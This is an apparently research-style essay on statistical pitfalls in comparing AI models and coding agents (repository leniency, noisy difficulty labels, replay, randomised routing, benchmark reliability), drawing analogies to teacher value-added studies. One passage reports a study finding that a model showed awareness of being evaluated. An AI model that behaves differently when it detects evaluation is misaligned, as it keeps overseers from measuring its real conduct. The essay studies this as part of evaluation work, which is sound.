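Projects differ greatly in how readily they accept an agent's work. After accounting for the pull request, the agent and the project's popularity, language and activity, Russo (2026) found in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that about 26% of the remaining variation in rejection, measured on a log-odds scale, lay between projects' code repositories. If a pull request has a 70% chance of acceptance in a typical repository, this implies about a 44% chance in one a standard deviation stricter and 87% in one a standard deviation more lenient. That range is wider than the gap between any two agents in the filtered data.

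Only 8.3% of repositories received pull requests from two or more of the five agents, so the obvious solution, comparing agents within the same repository, is rarely possible. In the other repositories, the data cannot distinguish a good agent from a lenient project.

An evaluator could instead control for a repository's past decisions. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software run faster. Acceptance was higher in repositories that had previously merged a larger share of other agent pull requests, rising from 33% to 84%. It also rose with the agent's own record in the repository, from 31–37% to 70%. Controlling for the agent's own record is risky because a good agent earns a good record, so the adjustment would remove part of the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

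Reviewers also affect what an acceptance or rejection means. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation. In their data, maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's, but clear failures made up 24% of Devin's inspected rejections and 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's were clear failures, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting only clear failures therefore removes most of Devin's apparent disadvantage, although the unexplained rejections could restore it.

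Reviewers' work can raise a coding agent's acceptance rate, much as a private tutor can raise a teacher's value-added estimate. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had given feedback that led to revisions, or had changed the code themselves, in 29 of the 49 merged Copilot pull requests they inspected, compared with only 1 of 167 for Codex. Acceptance also doesn't prove that a change works. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement by their criterion, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

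The person who launches an agent may also decide whether to merge its work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that peripheral developers were more likely than core developers to merge agents' changes without running any checks. An evaluator would want to control for the type of developer, but Russo could not identify who launched 81% of Devin's pull requests, compared with 0.1% or less for every other agent. Dropping these pull requests would remove most of Devin's data and almost none of the other agents'.

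Even with a perfect adjustment, the gap between two AI models might vary with the kind of task. Khan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* that maintainers of Android apps accepted 76.8% of Codex's pull requests and 28.0% of Copilot's. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between agents on iOS apps, although there were far fewer iOS pull requests.

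### What a noisy difficulty label leaves behind

Suppose Models G and H are equally able, but H's prompts are one unit harder on some difficulty scale, and each unit lowers either model's score by 20 percentage points. H's raw score is then 20 points lower than G's. With perfect difficulty labels, a regression would remove the whole gap.

Now suppose the labels have a reliability of 0.6. Among the prompts that each AI model received, 60% of the variance in labels reflects real difficulty and 40% is random error. A prompt labelled one unit harder than average is then only 0.6 units harder on average, because some labels are high by mistake. As with noisy prior scores, the regression therefore underestimates the cost of difficulty:

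estimated cost per unit = 0.6 × 20 = 12 points

The errors average out over each AI model's full set of prompts, so the average labels of the two sets still differ by one unit. The regression removes 12 points and leaves a false gap of 8:

false gap = (1 − reliability) × gap caused by difficulty = 0.4 × 20 = 8 points

More prompts would make this wrong answer more precise. With a million prompts each, G would still lead by 8 points, and the lead would look highly significant.

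If a label's errors are random, its reliability is the square of its correlation with true difficulty. A correlation of 0.87, as on the programming exam described earlier, would give a reliability of about 0.75 and leave a false gap of 5 points. A correlation of 0.35, as in the experiment with 65 AI models, would leave almost 18 of the 20 points.

Averaging two independent labels for each prompt raises the reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and cuts the false gap to 5 points. An evaluator who knows the reliability can also divide the estimated effect of difficulty by it, which gives the full 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. The evaluator can estimate reliability from the agreement between two raters, but only if the raters' mistakes are independent. If both raters mistake long prompts for hard ones, the estimate might be 0.8 when the true reliability is 0.6. The corrected effect would then be 12 / 0.8 = 15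 points, which still leaves a false gap of 5 points.

Controlling for the average label of each model's prompts does not help when an evaluator compares only two AI models. The average changes only when the model changes, so a regression cannot separate the effect of the average from the effect of the model. Controlling for class averages helps in schools because each teacher can have several classes.

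### A placebo test with a reference model

Rothstein tested value-added models by looking for teachers' effects on students' scores from the year before they taught them. A similar test, proposed here by analogy, could reveal bias from prompt sorting, but none of the studies cited has tried it.

The evaluator runs one fixed reference AI model on a random sample of the prompts that each compared AI model received, then adjusts the reference model's results with the same labels and the same estimated effect of difficulty. The reference model's ability is the same on every sample, so any gap between its adjusted scores that is larger than chance must come from differences in the prompts that the adjustment missed.

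In the example of G and H, suppose the reference model solves 70% of G's prompts and 50% of H's. Adjusting for the labels removes 12 of those 20 points, so the reference model still appears 8 points better on G's prompts than on H's. The adjustment therefore leaves about 8 points of bias, enough to account for all of G's apparent lead.

The test needs many prompts. With 1,000 prompts from each set, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a false gap of 8 points. With 200 from each set, the margin is about 9 points, so the test could easily miss that gap. A margin of 2 points would take about 4,400 prompts from each set.

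A reference model that solves nearly everything or nearly nothing would show no gap even if the prompts differed greatly in difficulty, so the evaluator should choose one with a moderate success rate. The difficulty labels also must not come from the reference model's own answers, because the adjustment would then tend to remove the gap even if the labels were bad.

Passing the test does not rule out bias. Users may send G the prompts that suit G in particular, and a reference model with different strengths would score no higher on those prompts than on others. Using several reference models from different developers would make the test stronger, but none of them would share all of G's strengths. For the same reason, the evaluator should not assume that subtracting 8 points from G's lead makes the comparison fair. After a failed test, it is better to improve the labels or replay the prompts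 on the compared AI models themselves.

The test also covers only the prompts. In the pull-request data, a reference agent could attempt the same tasks, but the same reviewers would not judge its work, so the test could not detect a repository whose reviewers are lenient. In long conversations, later prompts depend on earlier answers, so the evaluator should use only the opening prompts.

One live leaderboard partly avoids the need for such a test. On the site described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users choose an AI model to talk to, and the site sometimes asks them to compare its answer with another model's. Both models answer the same prompt, so general difficulty cancels out. But the prompt comes from someone who chose one of the two, and the conversation so far usually contains that model's earlier answers. Scale AI adds a term to its regression for the advantage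 or disadvantage of being the chosen model. This single term removes the average effect, but not the extra advantage of a model whose users bring it especially suitable prompts.

### Scores that nobody ran or published

A benchmark score may be missing because the test is expensive, the AI model is old, or the developer ran the test and kept the result private. Public data cannot show which reason applies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores are not missing at random, but this does not show how often developers hide weak results, and there is little direct evidence on that.

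Missing scores do not always bias an index such as Epoch AI's. Suppose an AI model with an ability of 0 takes three benchmarks of difficulty −1 and three of difficulty 1. It scores 73% on each easy benchmark and 27% on each hard one. If its developer publishes only the scores on the easy benchmarks, the raw average rises from 50% to 73%. But the index adjusts for difficulty, so its estimate of the model's ability is still 0.

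The adjustment fails when the developer selects results that are better than the AI model's ability predicts. Suppose another AI model with an ability of 0 takes six benchmarks, all of difficulty 0, and scores 62%, 57%, 52%, 48%, 43% and 38%. The average is 50%, as expected. If the developer publishes only the top three, the average is 57% and the index estimates an ability of about 0.28. The three published benchmarks are no easier than the other three, so adjusting for difficulty does not lower the estimate.

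If every developer does this to the same extent, the index underestimates how hard the benchmarks are, so much of the error cancels out when developers are compared with each other. A developer that publishes everything then looks about 0.28 worse than equally able competitors.

Specialisation can cause the same error without concealment. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests how well AI models recognise places in images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. If testers run a coding-focused AI model mainly on coding benchmarks, an index that measures only a single ability will overstate how well the model does on other tasks.

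Choices by the index's makers can add a similar bias. When an AI model had several results on one benchmark from different test settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. If repeated results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of two will be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of four about 3.1 points too high. AI models that people test often would therefore gain a small advantage. They also left out AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Changing this cut-off had little effect on their results, but that does not test whether selection has made the remaining scores too high.

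Independent evaluators could check whether the published scores are a favourable selection by running a random sample of the missing tests and comparing the results with the index's predictions. In the example with six benchmarks, the index would predict 57% on the three unpublished ones, but the AI model would average 43%. A consistent shortfall like this would show a favourable selection, whether the developer had hidden the missing scores or nobody had run the tests.

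## When can a comparison be designed to need little adjustment?

The adjustments described so far start from results already collected. An evaluator who can still decide which AI model answers which prompt can prevent most of the bias instead. The strongest design gives every AI model the same prompts. When the evaluator wants evidence from real use, the next best design replays logged prompts through all the AI models, and the third best routes live prompts at random.

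### The same prompts for every AI model

Shared prompts give every AI model an identical case mix, so the evaluator needs no difficulty labels. They also make the comparison more precise, because much of the shared difficulty cancels out, as it does in paired votes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error (SE) of the difference between two scores as:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

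The correlation measures how much the two AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If they answer separate sets of prompts, the correlation is zero and the last term disappears.

Suppose Model J solves 70% of 500 items, Model K solves 75% of the same items, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. The counts would be roughly as follows:

| | K solves | K fails |
|---|---|---|
| J solves | 312 | 38 |
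| J fails | 63 | 87 |

The standard errors of the two scores are about 2.0 and 1.9 points. If J and K had answered different items, the standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points. Pairing the results item by item reduces it to 2.0. K's five-point lead is then 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.8, which makes it significant at the usual 5% level. With different items for each AI model, the evaluator would need about 1,000 items per model to get the same precision.

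A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of AI models. On most tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single score. The formula gives this result when the correlation is 0.5 and both scores are equally noisy.

The gain from using the same test items in both conditions can be much smaller. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how AI models' accuracy changed when images were degraded. Testing models on the same images before and after degradation cut the standard error of that change by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images. Results on those recaptured images hardly varied, so there was little shared variation to remove.

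Once pairing has removed the shared difficulty, much of the remaining noise comes from AI models answering the same question differently on different attempts. Averaging several attempts reduces it. Wang gives the example of AI models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. With one attempt per problem, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one can detect 8. Pairing and averaging together lower the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

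The same approach helps developers compare checkpoints, which are versions of an AI model saved during training. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

These formulas can still overstate precision. Some reading tests have many questions about the same passage, and an AI model that misinterprets the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of a score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The paired formula can be adjusted in the same way. With fewer than a few hundred items, the usual standard errors become unreliable, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian method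 for paired results instead.

### Do the shared prompts represent the intended use?

Testing systems on identical prompts does not show whether those prompts represent the intended use. The standard error of 2.0 points in the example applies only to items like the 500 in the test, and the intended work may be quite different.

On Scale AI's leaderboard, both AI models in each comparison answer the same prompt, but only 12.4% of the prompts involve coding and 4.0% involve reasoning. When Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts and gained little on easier ones. Difficult prompts were too rare to give the thinking versions a clear advantage overall. A company that mostly has difficult prompts could therefore choose the wrong version from a fair comparison. It should first decide what mix of prompts the comparison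 needs to represent, then draw the shared prompts from that mix.

Giving both models the same prompts also becomes difficult after the first message of a conversation. If J asks a clarifying question and K writes a full answer, the same second message from the user cannot suit both. An evaluator can use a simulated user that responds to each model, but the later prompts will then differ, and the simulated user's behaviour becomes part of the test.

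### Replaying logged prompts

In a replay, the evaluator samples real prompts from the logs and runs every AI model on them. This includes the model that answered originally, so that all the models have the same instructions, tools and grader. Because every model gets the same prompts, users and routers don't determine which one gets the harder ones.

When an evaluator replays logged prompts on both models, users' choices still determine which prompts are in each log. Suppose model G beats model H by 6 points on prompts from G's log and loses by 2 points on prompts from H's log, perhaps because users have learned what each model does well. Replaying only G's log would make G look clearly better, while an equal mix of the two logs would give it a lead of 2 points. The evaluator should sample from both logs and report the result for each log as well as the combined result.

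Before releasing a new AI model, OpenAI uses replay to forecast its behaviour. The method, called Deployment Simulation, takes recent conversations, removes the older model's response and has the new model write another. After release, OpenAI can check the forecasts by making the same measurements on live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method substantially outperformed other forecasts for types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It also reports that the new model showed awareness of being evaluated about as often in replay as in live use, but not in traditional evaluations. These results are evidence that replay can predict how often an AI model misbehaves, but they don't test whether it ranks competing models correctly.

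Replay works best for the opening prompt, because later in a conversation the new AI model has to continue from another model's answers. If the original model misunderstood a request and the user spent three messages correcting it, the replay tests how well the new model recovers from that mistake, but not whether it would have understood the request at once.

Agents that use tools add another problem, because their environment may have changed since the original task. A programmer may already have fixed the bug, or a website may have changed its prices. The evaluator needs a saved copy of the original environment, which is easier to make for a code repository than for a live website or a company's internal systems.

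Privacy limits who can use replay. OpenAI points out that developers usually cannot share users' conversations with academics, safety organisations or other independent researchers. Outsiders can use conversations that people have agreed to make public, but those people and their prompts may not be typical. The work also grows quickly, since replaying 10,000 prompts on ten AI models produces 100,000 new answers, all of which people or software must grade.

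### Routing live prompts at random

Random routing assigns each live task to an AI model by chance. The groups of prompts will have the same difficulty on average, though they won't be identical. The users will also have the same skill on average, even if nobody has measured it. Each model can work through a whole conversation with its own user, and the evaluator can record real outcomes, such as whether a maintainer merges a change. Because the models work over the same period, changes in the outside world affect them equally on average.

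Difficulty labels still help reduce noise here, and errors in them no longer leave a systematic false gap like the one between G and H.

The main statistical drawback is the loss of pairing, since J and K answer different prompts. Estimating the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 2.0 points takes about 2,000 live prompts, half for each model. If both models answer the same prompts, 500 prompts are enough, for a total of 1,000 answers.

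The evaluator should usually randomise whole conversations or users, because if the AI model changed at every message, one model's mistakes would affect the other's prompts. Some users may switch models or leave because they dislike the one they were assigned. The analysis should keep them in their original group, since dropping them would bring back the bias that randomisation removes. If one agent's changes to a shared codebase could affect another agent's later tasks, the evaluator should randomise entire projects.

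Random assignment will give some users a weaker AI model than they would have chosen, which may be unacceptable in medical or other high-stakes uses. A developer can limit this harm by randomising a small share of low-risk traffic, but the result then applies only to that kind of traffic.

Chatbot Arena picks models at random and gives them the same prompts, but the conversations that Chiang and colleagues collected averaged only 1.3 turns, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

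### What admission lotteries add to value-added estimates

Education researchers can randomise only some assignments, as in the experiments that gave classes to teachers at random. School lotteries provide similar evidence on a larger scale. When a school has more applicants than places, a lottery often decides who gets an offer, and the winners and losers are alike on average. Some winners go elsewhere, so researchers divide one effect of the offer by another:

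effect of attending = effect of an offer on scores / effect of an offer on attendance

If an offer of a place at a school raises average scores by 0.06 standard deviations and the share of pupils who attend by 60 percentage points, attending the school raises scores by 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10 standard deviations. This assumes that an offer affects scores only by changing where pupils go to school.

Lottery estimates avoid the bias from sorting that value-added estimates may have, but they are noisier and, unlike value-added estimates, don't exist for every school. *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) combined the two kinds of estimate for 51 Boston schools, 28 of which had lotteries large enough to use.

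They first tested how well the value-added estimates predicted lottery winners' results. The slope was 0.86 with controls for prior scores and 0.95 with gain scores, so the predictions were fairly good on average. But the errors for individual lotteries were larger than chance could explain. With controls for prior scores, the bias had a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the 0.22 for the schools' true effects. Without any controls for pupils' traits or prior scores, the standard deviation of the bias was 0.50.

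The hybrid estimate is a weighted average of the value-added estimate after subtracting the average bias, the lottery evidence, and the average for all schools, with weights that depend on how noisy or biased each part is. Estimates for schools without lotteries also improve, because the lotteries elsewhere show how far to trust value-added estimates in general. Many pupils who lose a lottery also attend these schools, which provides some direct evidence about the schools' effects.

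This method assumes that bias has the same distribution at schools with and without lotteries. Angrist and colleagues could not check this directly, but among schools with lotteries, the estimated bias was unrelated to the number of applicants per place.

The hybrid method reduced the typical error by 20% to 30%. Angrist and colleagues then simulated closing the lowest-ranked district school and moving its pupils to an average one. The pupils' scores would rise by 0.06 standard deviations if the district ranked schools by raw scores, 0.24 if it used gain-score value-added estimates, 0.32 if it used hybrid estimates, and 0.37 if it knew every school's true effect.

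Later work found that this correction is not always worthwhile. In *Credible School Value-Added with Undersubscribed School Lotteries*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024) studied Denver and New York City, where a central system assigns places using families' preferences, schools' priorities and, in many cases, lottery numbers. They calculated each pupil's probability of an offer from each school and added these probabilities to the usual controls. In New York, this raised the slope from 0.93 to 0.99 for middle-school maths and from 0.78 to 0.96 for maths on the SAT, a college admissions test.

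The remaining bias was so small that a further correction based on the lotteries added more error than it removed. The correction helped when the value-added regression controlled only for older test scores, reducing the typical error for New York high schools by about 20%. Difficulty labels for prompts are often weaker controls than recent test scores, so a small randomised test may be especially useful in AI evaluation, though no study cited here has tested this.

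Evaluators could also control for probabilities when a router assigns prompts to AI models. If the router chose partly at random and recorded each model's chance of receiving each prompt, evaluators could compare results among prompts with the same chances. Prompts that always go to the strongest model allow no such comparison, so the router would have to send a few of them to other models.

### Combining usage logs with a small random test

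An evaluator might combine the two kinds of evidence using a simplified version of the Boston method. Suppose that one AI model leads another by 6 points in usage logs, after adjustment. The standard error is 1 point, but bias from sorting is typically about 3 points in either direction. In a small randomised test, the lead is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.

| Evidence | Lead | Variance from chance | Variance from bias | Total | Weight |
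|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | 6 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 29% |
| Randomised test | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 71% |

Each weight is proportional to one divided by the total variance:

combined lead = (6/10 + 2/4) / (1/10 + 1/4) = 3.1 points

The combined standard error is about 1.7 points, slightly smaller than the 2 points from the randomised test alone. If the evaluator ignored the bias, the logs would get 80% of the weight, and the estimate would be 5.2 points with a standard error of only 0.9.

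Collecting more logs would barely help, because even with unlimited logged prompts the bias would remain and the combined standard error would still be about 1.7. Making the randomised test four times as large would reduce the combined standard error to just under 1.

The calculation assumes that the bias averages zero across comparisons like this one and is unrelated to the true gap. To estimate its size, an evaluator could measure many pairs of AI models both ways and subtract the randomised result from the logged one for each pair. The average difference estimates the average bias. If it is not zero, the evaluator should subtract it from the logged gap before combining the results. The spread of the differences reveals how much the bias varies:

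variance of bias = variance of differences − variance from chance in the logs − variance from chance in the randomised tests

If the differences have a variance of 14, this gives 14 − 1 − 4 = 9, or a typical bias of 3 points (the square root of 9). With only 20 separate pairs, the 95% interval for the typical bias would run from about 1.8 to 5 points.

Errors can also average zero across pairs of models when their direction in each pair is predictable. If users consistently send harder prompts to expensive AI models, comparisons based on the logs will understate the more expensive model's lead in every pair. Randomly choosing which model's score to subtract from the other's would make these errors average zero, but the evaluator could still predict the direction of the bias in each pair. It is better to always subtract the cheaper model's score from the more expensive model's and estimate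 the average bias in that difference. The evaluator should repeat the randomised tests after a change in prices or routing, because the old estimate may no longer apply.

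## How stable are adjusted scores when the sample or the questions change?

Even an unbiased score depends partly on luck. A teacher gets a different class each year, and an AI model gets different questions on each version of a test, so either can move up or down a ranking without getting better or worse.

### From one year to the next

*The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) measured this instability among maths teachers in five large Florida school districts. It left out teachers with fewer than 15 pupils, whose estimates were extremely noisy. The correlation between a teacher's estimates in adjacent years was 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools, where most teachers have more pupils. Only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were still in it the next year, and about a tenth had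 fallen to the bottom fifth.

Noise in individual pupils' scores accounted for 30% to 60% of the variance in the estimates. Lasting differences between teachers made up about half of the rest in elementary schools and 70% in middle schools. The remainder came from temporary influences on a whole class, such as a disruptive pupil, a test that happened to match the lessons, or a real change in the teacher's work. Changes in teachers' experience and training explained less than 1% of this remainder in elementary schools and 2% to 7% in middle schools.

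The correlation between adjacent years is roughly the lasting share of the total variance:

stability = lasting variance / (lasting variance + temporary variance + pupil noise)

Averaging over several years divides the last two terms by the number of years. If stability is 0.3 with one year of data, it rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 / 2) = 0.46 with two years and 0.56 with three. The Florida results for elementary teachers were very close, at about 0.45 and 0.55. But averaging also hides real improvement or decline.

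A stable estimate can still be wrong. Raw class averages would be very stable if teachers got the same kind of pupils every year. In Florida, the regression that controlled for prior scores gave the highest correlations between years, and McCaffrey and colleagues suspected this was partly because it had failed to remove lasting differences between teachers' pupils. Stable rankings alone are therefore not a good enough reason for an evaluator to prefer an adjustment method.

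### Next year or a whole career?

A low correlation between two years understates how much one year reveals about a teacher, because both years are noisy. Staiger and Kane (2013), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, argued that a principal deciding whether to keep a teacher needs to know how well one year predicts the teacher's whole career. If a teacher's underlying effectiveness is constant and the errors in different years are unrelated, the two correlations have a simple relationship:

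correlation with career = √(correlation between two years)

A correlation of 0.36 between years therefore implies a correlation of 0.6 with the career average. Staiger and Kane checked the formula in three districts, using teachers with six to nine years of results. Correlations between years ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, which implies career correlations of 0.50 to 0.78. The actual career correlations were 0.55 to 0.78. This check is slightly generous because the career average includes the year used to predict it. It also excludes teachers who taught for less than six years.

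Of the maths teachers in one district who were in the bottom quarter after a single year, 55% were also in the bottom quarter over their careers and 5% were in the top quarter. A replacement drawn at random from all teachers would have a 25% chance of being in the top quarter. Staiger and Kane concluded that a principal who fears losing an excellent teacher has more reason to replace a low scorer than to keep one.

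McCaffrey and colleagues had derived the same square root, but they were less impressed by what a district could gain. Even if it knew every teacher's true effectiveness and kept only the best 60%, average effectiveness would rise by only about 0.04 standard deviations of pupils' scores. Using one year of estimates would still help, but the gain would be 47% smaller for elementary teachers.

A company choosing an AI model has a problem like the principal's. It wants to know how the AI model will do on thousands of future tasks, and a second short test is only another noisy measure of that. If two such tests correlated at 0.64, each would correlate at about 0.8 with performance on the full range of tasks.

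### Apparent effects on pupils' height

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reports a placebo test using pupils' height, which teachers cannot plausibly change. New York City schools measure height every year, so the researchers replaced test scores with height in ordinary value-added regressions for fourth and fifth graders.

Teachers appeared to affect height almost as much as learning. In fourth grade, the standard deviation of their estimated effects was 0.22 for height, compared with 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English. Having a teacher one standard deviation above average seemed to make a child about two-thirds of an inch taller. This apparent effect remained after shrinkage. Controlling for the school reduced the standard deviation for height to about 0.16 but did not eliminate the effect.

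Bitler and colleagues found little sign that schools had sorted tall children to particular teachers. A teacher's apparent effect on height in one year had almost no correlation with the same teacher's effect on height in another year, or with their effect on test scores. Chance differences between individual pupils could not explain the whole result either. When the researchers randomly shuffled pupils among teachers 499 times, the false effects on height varied less than in the real data.

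The most likely explanation is noise shared by a whole class for one year. For example, staff may have measured one class with its shoes on. Suppose these shared errors have a variance of 0.05, pupils' heights within a class have a variance of 0.36 after the usual controls, and each teacher has one class of 20. Class averages then have a variance of 0.05 + 0.36 / 20 = 0.068. A regression that allows only for teachers and pupils subtracts the 0.018 due to pupils and attributes the remaining 0.05 to teachers. This is a standard deviation of 0.22, so teachers seem to have large effects on height when they have none.

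Several years of data can reveal the mistake. If the class errors in different years are unrelated, a teacher who seemed to make children taller last year is no more likely than other teachers to seem to do so this year. Regressions with a separate term for each class rely on this, and in New York they correctly showed no effect on height. The simpler regressions showed a similar false effect in a national survey where trained assessors measured young children, so careless measurement in New York cannot fully explain the false effect there.

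Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* argues that its result does not discredit all value-added estimates, but warns about the simpler single-year versions that many districts and states use. The height test is also a weak check for sorting on achievement, because schools that group pupils by test scores may ignore their height.

An AI evaluator could run a similar placebo test, though none of the studies cited here has done so. The evaluator would enter one AI model several times under different names, on different days, with the same questions. The true differences between these entries are zero. If their scores differ by more than the usual run-to-run noise predicts, something that affects a whole session, such as a server fault or a change in the grading software, is adding noise that more questions in the same session would not remove.

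### When a teacher's effect varies by question

So far, each teacher has had a single effect on the whole test. But a teacher may be better at teaching proportions than geometry, and next year's test may contain more geometry. Gilbert and colleagues therefore split a pupil's result on an item, after allowing for prior scores and the item's general difficulty, into four parts:

result = teacher's average effect + teacher's extra effect on this item + pupil's deviation + remaining chance

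Call their variances V, Vi, Vp and Ve. When an analyst averages independent quantities, the variance falls in proportion to their number. With I items and J pupils, the variance of a class's average result is:

V + Vi / I + Vp / J + Ve / (I × J)

Only V reflects differences that would remain on a new set of items, so:

reliability = V / (V + Vi / I + Vp / J + Ve / (I × J))

The formula omits the items' general difficulty because all the pupils answer the same items, so a hard test lowers every class's average equally. Large classes are not enough, because the term Vi / I remains even with unlimited pupils.

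Standard methods use only the total score, so they cannot tell a good teacher from one whose strengths happened to match the test. They count Vi / I as part of the teacher's effect, which moves it into the top of the fraction as well:

apparent reliability = (V + Vi / I) / (V + Vi / I + Vp / J + Ve / (I × J))

In an invented example, V is 0.02, Vi is 0.04, and the last two terms together stay at 0.012:

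| Items on the test | Apparent reliability | Reliability on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The shortest test looks the most reliable and is actually the least.

Gilbert and colleagues applied their method to 16 academic outcomes from eight US studies and found that standard methods overstated reliability by 0.09 on average. The median was only 0.04, because many of the tests were long, but for five outcomes the error was 0.10 or more. The data came from trials of educational programmes, many of which grouped pupils by school instead of by class, so the size of the error in state teacher ratings is unknown. However, state tests usually change their questions every year, and some of the instability that analysts attribute to teachers or pupils may come from that change. A longer test would reduce that part of the instability without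 requiring another year of results.

### More questions or more runs?

The same reasoning carries over to AI models that all answer the same items. There are no pupils to average over, but an evaluator can run each AI model several times on each item. The formula for I items and R runs, adapted here from the one for teachers, is:

reliability = V / (V + Vi / I + Ve / (I × R))

V is now the variance of the AI models' true success rates. Vi measures how much easier or harder particular items are for an AI model than its overall ability predicts (the model-by-item interaction), and Ve measures how much an AI model's results vary when it repeats an item. Suppose V is 0.0025, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and Vi and Ve are both 0.10.

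| Design | Answers per AI model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run | 200 | 0.71 |
| 200 items, ten runs | 2,000 | 0.82 |
| 400 items, one run | 400 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 items, one run | 2,000 | 0.96 |

With 200 items, no number of runs can raise reliability above 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.10 / 200) = 0.83. A single run of 400 items reaches that level with a fifth of the answers that ten runs of 200 items require. Repeated runs are still useful when new items are expensive to write and check.

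Repeating a test on the same items can also make scores look more stable than they would be on new items. If an evaluator tested the AI models twice on the same 200 items, with ten runs each time, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.98. If the second test used 200 new items, the correlation would be only 0.82. In NIST's terms, the first figure concerns benchmark accuracy and the second concerns generalized accuracy.

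Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit with 16 AI models, 99 recent programming problems, two prompts and five runs. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval around an AI model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median AI model. They recommend two or three runs, mainly to measure the run-to-run noise. Their limit applies to a single AI model's score, where much of the uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Extra runs help more in the paired comparisons described earlier, because most of those differences cancel out.

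An AI judge may score some models too high on every question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding judges reduces this source of error, but adding items does not. In the example above, suppose these biases have a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of about 3 points. With one judge, 200 items and one run, reliability falls from 0.71 to 0.56, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.71. Keeping the 200 items and averaging over four judges would give about 0.67.

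The formula also assumes that each item adds new evidence. A near-copy of an old question, or a second listing of the same benchmark, adds little. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, re-listed existing benchmarks in a collection that covers 354 versions and settings of AI models. When every listing had equal weight, the model entries moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. Both shifts are small in a list of 354, but two places could matter a lot near the top.

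### Two votes out of 57,477

First place can be insecure even when the sample is large. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader on Chatbot Arena and similar sites. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two AI models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the ratings to check whether the leader changed.

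Removing two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker AI model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a surprising defeat has more influence than a defeat by an equal, because the result is further from the prediction.

Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, so their result does not measure how much rankings vary by chance. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the same AI model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other sets of AI comparisons they examined, the top model stayed first in every trial. Nor does removing the two votes show that the runner-up is the real winner, because deleting votes that hurt one AI model would bias the ranking in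 its favour. The result is best read as a near tie between the two versions of GPT-4.

Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that treat AI models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, but removing 29 votes still changed which AI models shared first place.

MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert graders, had much more stable rankings. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the better questions and graders probably explain this. But MT-bench compared only six AI models, and scores may be further apart when fewer models are compared.

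### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

The AI model with the highest score has usually been lucky as well as good. If ten AI models would each solve 75% of an unlimited supply of tasks, each one's score on a test of 500 tasks would have a standard error of 1.9 points. If the scores were independent, the highest of the ten would be about 3 points too high on average. AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their scores differ less by chance. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the highest score would still be about 2 points too high on average.

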